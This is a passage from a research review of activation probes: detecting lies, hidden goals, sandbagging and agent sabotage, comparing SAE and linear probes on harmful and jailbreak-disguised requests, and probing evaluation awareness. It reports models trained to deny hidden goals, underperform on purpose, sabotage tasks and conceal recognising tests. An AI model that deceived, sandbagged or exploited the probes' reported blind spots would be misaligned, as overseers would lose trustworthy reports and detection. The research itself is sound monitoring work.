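The deeper layer is better for the convincing game and the gender secret but much worse for wrong choices, so the mean is nearly the same at both layers. The mean also hides where methods differ. At 66% depth, the linear probe scores 0.10 higher on average than difference in means, entirely because of the convincing game, where it scores 0.84 and difference in means scores 0.44. On the other three types, the differences are small and cancel out.

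No single kind of training example worked best for every type of lie. At 20% depth, training on exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for wrong choices, and omissions for denied knowledge. A mixture of all three was not the best for any type of lie at either depth.

The scores for wrong choices may partly reflect bad labels. In this dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the user has a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answers marked as correct in the Llama-3.3-70B data. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Similar errors in Mistral's data could explain why even a probe trained on this type of lie reaches only about 0.8.

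### Lies in the same words as the truth

Denied knowledge needs a different explanation, because a score of 0.13 is far lower than guessing would produce. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a setting in which a user states a harmful intent and the model claims not to know something it does know. Moustafa and colleagues suggest the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to a fabrication.

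The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. In Llama's replies, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while most honest replies claim it. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. A probe that has learned to associate deception with confident claims would score these lies as honest. Probes for evaluation awareness can have a similar problem when they respond to the format of a test.

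To separate wording from lying, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tried two kinds of direction on them:

- The persona direction comes from role play. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference in means between the two groups.
- The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 whose answers nobody could know. They placed the same denials after every question and again took the difference in means.

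On a dataset this small, even a random direction can score fairly high, so they also tested 1,000 random directions. The top 2.5% of these scored 0.733 or more. The persona directions fell below that cutoff, at about 0.72, while the knowledge direction scored 0.793. The knowledge direction also beat the random directions clearly in Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the honest denials are answers to different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the subject of the question.

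The persona direction did well on most other lies. In Llama, a version with additional characters had a mean AUROC of 0.899 over five datasets. Adding the knowledge direction brought the mean to 0.906, which is not a clear improvement, but it raised the score by 0.066 on the replies where a lie and an honest answer use the same words. Anyone who looked only at the mean would drop the one component that helps with those replies.

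These results fit the distinction between intending to mislead and believing a statement to be false. The persona direction seems to detect a deceptive manner. A flat "I do not know" has no such manner, so recognising it as a lie requires information about what the model knows. For Qwen, though, the persona direction failed on several kinds of lie, and Al Zami and colleagues could not fully explain why.

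AUROC alone can also make detection look better than it is. At Llama's middle layer, an instruction-pair probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 on denied knowledge. But it flagged none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary replies exceeded it.

### Choosing which directions to keep

Other research has found more similarity between different lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in four other languages perfectly, and a detector built on one model also worked on models from other developers. All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and all the lies were instructed, so the results show that instructed lies resemble one another across languages and small models, but not that they resemble denied knowledge or sandbagging.

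In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue that a probe can transfer well if it uses only some of the information in the activations. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They found the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most, and then searched for the small set of components that worked best on the new dataset. They chose the components using labelled examples from that dataset, but learned the probe's weights only from role play.

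| Information available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that a probe trained on lies told in role play can detect quite different deception, provided that it ignores most of what distinguishes the training examples. Like the 0.797 of Natarajan and colleagues, this result is an upper bound that requires labels from the target. The method in the middle row doesn't need those labels. For each component, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. This worked well for insider trading but closed only a quarter of the gap for sandbagging.

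The selected components also differ between targets. Yoo and Skapars used three test datasets, two of them about insider trading. The searches over the full datasets selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one set. So role play has something in common with each kind of deception, but what they share mostly differs from one kind to the next.

### What the FIBS probes do differently

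The strongest evidence for a general detector comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, rather than intentions or misleading truths. A statement that turns out to be true still counts if the model believed it was false.

The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half end with a falsehood, and in most of the conversations, the earlier text shows whether the last statement is true. For example, an assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only whether the first answer was dishonest or only whether the second was "yes".

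Their largest probe is a small neural network with about 7 million weights. It combines activations from six layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange, whereas a standard linear probe uses a single layer. Simpler probes trained on the same data did almost as well in most of the larger models.

They also question the model at test time. In one sabotage test, an agent has a normal task and a hidden instruction to do something else. After each step, they add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe therefore only has to detect that one of the answers would be false, not that sabotage occurred. In effect, the question turns many kinds of misconduct into the same kind of lie, which may explain much of why the method works so broadly.

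The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of sabotage tasks, slightly outperforming language models that monitored the agents' actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on politically motivated falsehoods by Chinese models. Every probe scored at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

The variety of lies in the training data seems to matter less than their number. With 15,000 training examples, varying the number of sources changed the average AUROC on sabotage by at most 0.015, while adding examples kept improving the probes up to the full dataset. This test covered only sabotage, so variety could still matter for other kinds of lies.

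### Do weak settings remain?

Cooney and colleagues trained models to have a hidden goal or belief and to deny it when asked. On these models, the instruction-pair probe's median AUROC fell to 0.75, from 0.91 on prompted lies, and its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one model of their own. The table compares false denials of a model's real goal with true denials of goals it doesn't have. "Self-report" uses no probe. It measures how much more likely the model is to give an admission than a denial when asked whether it responded truthfully.

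| What the model hides | Probe (AUROC) | Self-report (AUROC) | Lies the probe catches at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| It invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| It promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| It believes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| It does badly on maths on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| **Median of all eight models** | **0.91** | **0.91** | **40%** |

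The two methods tie at the median, but self-report is far better at detecting a hidden belief about the user's gender, and the probe is better at detecting invented citations. AUROC also overstates how useful the probe would be in practice. The probe scores 0.90 on self-promotion but catches only one lie in six when it can flag at most 2% of honest replies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it. If so, its denials aren't lies, and the probe is right not to flag them. When they put an example of the model's own maths answers earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The increase supports their explanation, but the added example also makes the task more like the training data, where the conversation itself contains evidence against the false statement. The experiment can't rule out that the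 probe needs such evidence.

A similar caveat applies to the cloud provider model, which promotes the provider only to business customers. When a free user asks about this goal, the model denies it too, and the probe rarely flags the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal. Whether the denial is a lie then depends on whether we attribute beliefs to the model or to the persona.

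### Should "deception" have one row in a results table?

Honesty should not be treated as a single row when comparing the linear probes in common use. The standard probe scores 0.984 on one kind of deception and 0.374 on another, so the mean can fall almost anywhere between these figures depending on how many of each kind are included. A single row for statements the model knows to be false is easier to defend if detection involves giving the model a suitable follow-up question, as with the FIBS probes. Even with that method, results for hidden goals vary too widely to summarize in one number.

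A table probably doesn't need a separate row for each of the sixteen types of deception that Natarajan and colleagues distinguish, because probes for types that sound different to people can give nearly the same scores. When they compared how their specialised probes scored the same replies, the probes fell into four groups. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, for example, gave very similar scores, while the probe for invented sources gave different ones.

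The results support separate rows for at least instructed lies, denied knowledge, hidden goals and sandbagging. Misleading truths also need a row, but there are few scores to put in it. The FIBS probes exclude them by design, and Liars' Bench defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. The main scores available are for evasions and half-truths that Natarajan and colleagues told a model to produce, so little is known about how well any method detects a model that misleads with the truth without being told to.

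## Do sparse autoencoders do as well on harmful intent as on simple topics?

Detectors built on SAE features do worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent, and slightly worse on most simpler concepts. A mean over many concepts therefore ranks the two methods correctly for intent, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap, which depends on how many features the detector uses and how much the test data differ from the training data.

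A request has harmful intent if the user wants help with something harmful. "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program. "Could you write a friendly message asking my grandmother for her bank password?" may well be attempted fraud, though it contains no violent words. A topic such as baseball has its own vocabulary, but recognising intent requires inferring what the user means to do with the answer.

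### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They expected a linear probe to do at least as well as SAE features on data similar to its training data, because it can use everything in the activations. They expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

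The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some of the harmful requests in two ways:

- They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by having it play a character. These requests kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked.
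- They embedded harmful requests in a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text. All the alarming words are still there, but the user no longer wants anything harmful, so the label changes to "harmless".

This gave 4,046 training examples. For the shifted test, they collected 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. They also used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

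SAE features helped clean the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such formatting differences before comparing the methods. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

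### Nearly perfect until the data change

The linear probe had an AUROC of almost 1 even on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples well. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training examples. But these small sets did clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data, and Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Finetuning the SAEs on chats closed about half of that second gap.

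They also trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE. Such a probe can draw on all the features at once, so any loss comes from information that the SAE discards or distorts. The AUROC values below for rebuilt activations follow from the differences they report:

| What the linear probe reads | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
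| Activations rebuilt by the SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Activations rebuilt by an SAE finetuned on chats | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The SAE seems to lose almost nothing on data like the probes' training data. On shifted data, the probe on rebuilt activations misranks about 5% of pairs, while the probe on the original activations misranks about 0.1%. A benchmark that tests detectors only on familiar data would miss this difference, whatever concepts it included.

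The linear probe may have scored 0.999 without recognising intent. Smith and colleagues describe adding jailbreaks only to harmful requests. If no harmless request had one, a probe could learn to label role-play instructions "harmful" and instructions to process a text "harmless". The jailbreaks and tasks in the shifted test are worded differently but are similar in kind, so this shortcut could still work there.

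Later evidence gives some reason for doubt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines whether probes for harmful requests detect more than a prompt's words. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat detection by words alone. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

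### Did the experiment test SAEs or sparse probes?

Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to remove biases from classifiers, objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from these sparse probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He would not necessarily expect them to, even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing. He thinks a fairer test of SAEs is to have people inspect the features and decide which ones a classifier may use.

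One of the study's authors replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The author would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs are poor. The author added that this was only one of several disappointing results that led the team to do less research on SAEs.

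Marks's objection applies to the probes on a few features, but not to the probes on rebuilt activations. If the SAE's decomposition were complete, the rebuilt activations would equal the original ones, and a probe would do equally well on both. The drop to 0.95 therefore shows a flaw in these SAEs. It is unclear how much of the sparse probes' shortfall comes from this flaw and how much comes from limiting a probe to a few features.

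Another commenter in the same discussion questioned the labels. A model might represent harmful intent in a way that mostly, but not entirely, matches the benchmark's labels. An SAE that captured this representation would lose points wherever the two differ, while a linear probe would fit the labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test for understanding the model, but a detector used to block harmful requests needs to agree with people's labels.

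### How often do SAE probes win across 113 datasets?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. In 21 of these, the task is to tell whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Many others concern facts about people and places or the subject of a news article. Fewer require inference, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The datasets closest to harmful intent cover toxicity, hate speech and spam.

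The researchers mostly used Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. To simulate choosing a method for practical use, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. The SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also brought no average improvement when there were few training examples or when one class was rare. For data with many wrong labels, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a linear probe and again found no advantage.

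SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets. This matches the published scores for 46 datasets, where the SAE probe leads on one, a set of yes-or-no questions about everyday common sense (0.708 to 0.695). One win is too few to tell which kind of concept suits SAEs, so the table averages the AUROC scores by kind of concept to compare the size of the losses. Two of the four probes read only the last token. The third uses each SAE feature's highest value in the text, and the fourth is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation.

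| Kind of concept | Datasets | Linear, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, highest value | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a given phrase | 7 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Fact about a person, place or work | 12 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| Common sense, morality, logic, paraphrase | 6 | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.850 |
| Hate speech, emotions in tweets | 3 | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.796 | 0.813 |
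| Other, such as news topics and code | 18 | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| **All** | **46** | **0.934** | **0.919** | **0.924** | **0.940** |

At the last token, the linear probe leads the SAE probe by 0.015 overall. Its lead is only 0.001 for phrases, but more than 0.03 for logic and common sense and for hate speech and emotions. These larger gaps may not mean that SAEs are especially bad at abstract concepts, because the linear probe also does worse on these groups, which leaves more room for a gap. Compared with the linear probe, the SAE probe ranks 17% more pairs wrongly on facts, 21% more on logic and common sense, and 15% more on hate speech and emotions. By this measure, the SAE probe's disadvantage hardly depends on the kind of concept, except for phrases, where both methods make too few errors to compare.

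How a method combines tokens matters more. The SAE probe that uses the highest values beats the last-token linear probe by about 0.06 on hate speech and emotions, and loses by about as much on logic and common sense. A slur can appear anywhere in a text, so using the highest value is likely to detect it. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, which favours the last-token probe. The overall means differ by only 0.010 because these opposite results mostly cancel out.

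Comparing an SAE probe that sees the whole text with a linear probe that sees only the last token is also unfair. Using the highest values across the text raised the SAE's win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added the attention probe. The SAE's remaining leads in the published scores are small and spread across different kinds of task, including questions about a character's beliefs, entertainment news and places in New York's time zone. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried harder to find a strong alternative.

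### Phrases can fail too

An earlier blog post by Kantamneni and Engels reported that, when many of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes had their clearest advantage in detecting particular phrases. If one feature already corresponds to "living room", a probe that relies on it can't easily fit the wrong labels. The advantage was probably partly luck. When the researchers later used validation data to choose between methods, they could not reliably predict which one would do better.

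A single feature can fail badly on shifted data. Using the same phrase datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on English texts and tested them on translations. The "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it does not respond to the French phrase at all. In the earlier post, SAE probes did clearly worse than ordinary methods only on translations. On other kinds of shift, such as replacing historical figures with fictional characters, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

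SAE probes can generalise poorly even for a surface concept. Comparing harmful intent on shifted data with topics on familiar data would therefore mix up the effect of the kind of concept with the effect of the change in data. A fair comparison would test both kinds of concept on both familiar and shifted data.

### Is intent spread over many features?

A common explanation for the trouble with harmful intent is that a topic has its own feature, while the model represents an inferential concept through many. Kantamneni and colleagues also scored the best single feature for some of their datasets, which allows a rough check of this explanation. The single features come from a different SAE than the sets of 128, so small differences in score mean little.

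| Concept | Best single feature | 128 features | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Message is spam | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Question is about a character's beliefs | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

The single feature detects the phrase almost perfectly but is not much better than guessing for beliefs, while 128 features detect both well. The task in the last row is probably easier than it looks, because a question's wording may reveal its type. In the same collection, the best feature for questions about causes responds to questions that begin with "Why".

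In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness. They then used transcoders to trace which features inside the model produce each probe's score. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of one part of a layer.

In Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer carry most of the traceable signal for toxicity. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. For truthfulness, the influence is more widely spread, and much of it passes through features that the model also uses to choose its next word. Removing the features that only the probe relies on reduced the toxicity score by 60% but the truthfulness score by only 29%. For reasoning, the useful features differed so much from prompt to prompt that they could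 not reliably predict the probe's score.

This fits the idea that inferential concepts are more distributed, but the evidence is thin because it covers only four concepts in two small models, and the contrast was weaker in the second model. Palit and colleagues meant toxicity to capture intent and paired their examples so that keywords alone would not reveal it. The probe still depends heavily on features for offensive words, so a concept that seems to require inference can be partly a surface concept in practice.

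Distribution across features also can't be the whole explanation, because a probe on rebuilt activations can combine any number of features, and it still lost accuracy on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues think several causes probably contribute. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and the SAE may represent some of the relevant concepts badly or leave them out. It may also have features for accidental patterns that are just as good as those for the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't prevent it from relying on shortcuts.

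### What happens when concepts occur together?

Intent is hard to separate from vocabulary partly because the two usually occur together in the data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with simpler concepts. The researchers generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how often, for example, positive sentiment occurred in sentences about science. They trained several kinds of SAE and linear probes on data with different degrees of correlation between these concepts, and tested them in two small models.

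A method's score is the correlation between a concept's labels and the output that best matches that concept, averaged over the concepts. Linear probes scored higher than SAEs when the two concepts had a correlation of up to 0.9 in the training data. The probes' scores stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 between the concepts and then fell. One type of SAE, which learns from the differences between pairs of texts, had steady scores even when the two concepts always occurred together, but they were lower than the probes' scores on less correlated data.

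This score favours probes, because each probe has a single output for its concept while an SAE may divide the concept among several features. Here, most features responded to only one concept, but it usually took about ten features to detect a concept as well as possible. Harmful intent is not unusual in needing ten or twenty features, since tense and voice do too, and they are grammatical properties that require no inference about a speaker.

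Features that look cleanly separated when used to detect concepts can still affect other concepts when used for steering. Mueller and colleagues strengthened the best feature for each concept and divided its effect on that concept by its total effect on the others. In Gemma-2-2B, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the SAE and the correlation in its training data, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect.

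Requests whose intent is hard to classify often combine familiar parts in new ways, such as violent words with an innocent purpose. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this kind of shift. In its toy example, the training data combine the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Both linear probes and SAEs can fail on the missing combination, even when the SAE is trained with full supervision. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features for each activation instead of relying on a trained encoder, recovers all three concepts. If the result carries over to language models, some of the SAEs' difficulty comes from the encoder, and a better encoder might fix it. The linear probe's success on one set of disguised requests also wouldn't guarantee success on the next.

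### How much can one safety concept show?

The harmful-intent study tests one concept well enough to be a counterexample to the claim that SAE features generally make detectors more reliable on unfamiliar data. It can't show that SAEs are worse on safety-relevant concepts in general, because it covers only that concept in one model, and its linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE probe could at best have matched it.

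Results for other safety-relevant concepts are mixed. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, also on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think this advantage may come from comparing SAE probes with weak alternatives. They raise a similar concern about another study, in which SAE probes did better on several safety-relevant datasets but were compared only with probes that read a single token.

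Suppose SAE probes were better than linear probes on one safety-relevant concept in five. A study of one concept chosen at random would still find the linear probe better 80% of the time, and a study of three would find it better on all three about half the time.

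## Do probes for evaluation awareness read the situation or the format?

Probes distinguish tests from ordinary requests well in datasets where the two also differ in format. When one researcher varied the format independently of whether the prompt was a test, the standard probe's output tracked the format. It is still unclear whether any probe detects more than format, partly because it's hard to establish how a model represents its situation.

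Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Under the definition in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the third condition with an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

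Almost all the probing research is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which belongs to the second condition. Researchers have hardly probed for the other two conditions. The nearest exceptions concern whether a model recognises its own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a direction that strongly affects whether the model claims a text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), steering made a model claim to have written nearly every summary it saw, or nearly none. A score for evaluation awareness is therefore weak evidence of situational awareness as a whole.

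Researchers look inside the model because asking it whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is. Developers have started to publish what they find. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those figures come from an investigator with several interpretability tools, but much of the published research uses simple probes.

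### A probe trained on yes and no

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe that several later studies reuse. They wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with yes and no as the options. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.3-70B once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". The probe is the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. A new prompt's score is the probe's output averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

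They tested this probe and five others on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. At their best layers, the six probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. The yes-or-no probe reached 0.816 and worked best on other datasets.

The probe seemed to work. Its training questions contained no benchmark items, so it could not have learned from them what benchmarks look like. It clearly beat classifiers based on a prompt's length (0.584) or its number of special characters (0.598), and random directions at the same layer (0.517). It also flagged most prompts in three of four deception tests (100% for insider trading, 94% for sandbagging and 81% for role play), and 37% in the fourth, a set of short scenarios that reward lying. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that models may already recognise many safety tests as artificial. But they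 noticed that the flagged prompts often had more structure, and that the probe mistook some real users' maths questions for tests.

### What else separates the two halves of SAD?

The testing prompts in SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real requests from users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a bag-of-words classifier to tell them apart and got an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to testing and words such as "write" to deployment. The classifier learned from SAD's labels and the yes-or-no probe did not, so this doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same differences. But it makes a high score on SAD weak evidence of anything more than sensitivity to format.

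Noël also measured how well a meaningless direction scores. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, had applied the yes-or-no method to smaller models. Noël kept the training questions but randomly chose which answer to each one counted as "testing". The resulting directions' AUROCs were still 70–116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC was 0.69, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt's layout.

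Scores this high are possible because the method reports the best of many layers and reverses the sign when an AUROC is below 0.5. The 0.816 in Llama is well above these figures. But Nguyen and colleagues did not pick the best of 80 layers for their random directions, so their 0.517 is too low a baseline.

Probe scores also depend on the wording of the prompts used to train the probe. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing deployment and kept the task the same. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 across the 36 combinations. Overall differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores, far less than differences in how each model responded to particular wordings. This sensitivity to wording may be why *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights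 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores rise with model size, while Manek found no such general rule.

### Devbunova's four cells

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two differences by crossing them. A prompt can come from an evaluation or from deployment, and it can have the format of a test or a casual one. This gives four cells:

- Evaluation items in test format are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of knowledge, school science and maths.
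- Casual deployment prompts are first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Devbunova matched their lengths to those of the benchmark items.
- Deployment prompts in test format are ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- Casual evaluation items are the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

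The standard probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. It learns only from the first two cells, as is usual in this research. A second probe learns from all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe flagged as evaluation at layer 24:

| Origin | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
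| Evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies 99% of prompts correctly in the two cells it was trained on, but 51% across all four cells weighted equally, which is about chance. Results at other layers were nearly the same.

Two further checks support the view that the probe responds to format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual deployment prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe flagged almost none of them. DeepSeek-V3 had also mistakenly filled in an answer in some of the rewritten tests. The probe flagged 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, when the prompts looked more like real test items.

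### Has the second probe learned the situation?

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context of a prompt once format no longer predicts the label. The drop in false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the second probe doesn't rely on format alone. But it could have learned to recognise the datasets. Only the two deployment cells come from ShareGPT, so a probe that recognises the topics of ShareGPT messages would do well in all four cells. Devbunova held back 20% of the prompts for testing, but they come from the same sources as the training prompts.

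The casual evaluation items make this explanation more likely. Devbunova used the first line of each MuTual dialogue, which is everyday conversation, and left out the later question that makes the dialogue a test item. Nothing in the first line shows that it belongs to an evaluation, so the standard probe's 0% is hardly a mistake. The second probe's 100% is harder to explain unless that probe detects the style of MuTual dialogues. Devbunova describes these items as only an approximation of a conversational evaluation.

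In the paper's small test on new sources, neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, AdvBench. If the second probe had learned to recognise evaluations in any format, it should have flagged some of them, unless the model treats such requests as real. The standard probe's score in the first row is also less informative than it looks, because Devbunova set aside no test examples for that probe.

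These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The dependence on format probably extends to other models, since the benchmarks and chat collections that researchers compare nearly always differ in format. It is less certain that training on four cells would work as well on other models.

### When is a false alarm false?

Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model takes it to be. If a user's question looks exactly like an exam question, a model may well conclude that it is being tested. A probe that flags the question would then correctly detect the model's conclusion, even though it would be scored as wrong against the label.

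Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to obtain a label for what the model recognises. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers with the sign, depending on what the system prompt stated about the situation:

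| Prompts | Nothing stated | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Without other information, this model relies heavily on format. But it stops using the sign on the same MMLU questions when told they are not an evaluation, so the sign doesn't simply mark multiple-choice questions. Llama may similarly have taken many of Devbunova's rewritten prompts for tests. If so, some of the 94.5% are not errors about Llama's view. Her data can't settle this because we don't know whether Llama took each prompt for a test.

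Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether probes could predict the sign from activations just before the model starts reasoning. They built the probes on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the sign means. One probe is the difference in mean activations between prompts that state different contexts, such as talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Another is a difference in means based on whether the original model's reasoning mentioned a test.

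| Test data | From stated contexts (AUROC) | From the model's reasoning (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| **Mean** | **0.59** | **0.67** |
| **Median** | **0.49** | **0.66** |

The first probe's 0.93 is misleading because every BIG-Bench Hard prompt in this experiment begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the probe does no better than guessing. The second probe also does well on WildChat, but not on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. Two newer methods for reading activations had medians of 0.717 and 0.632.

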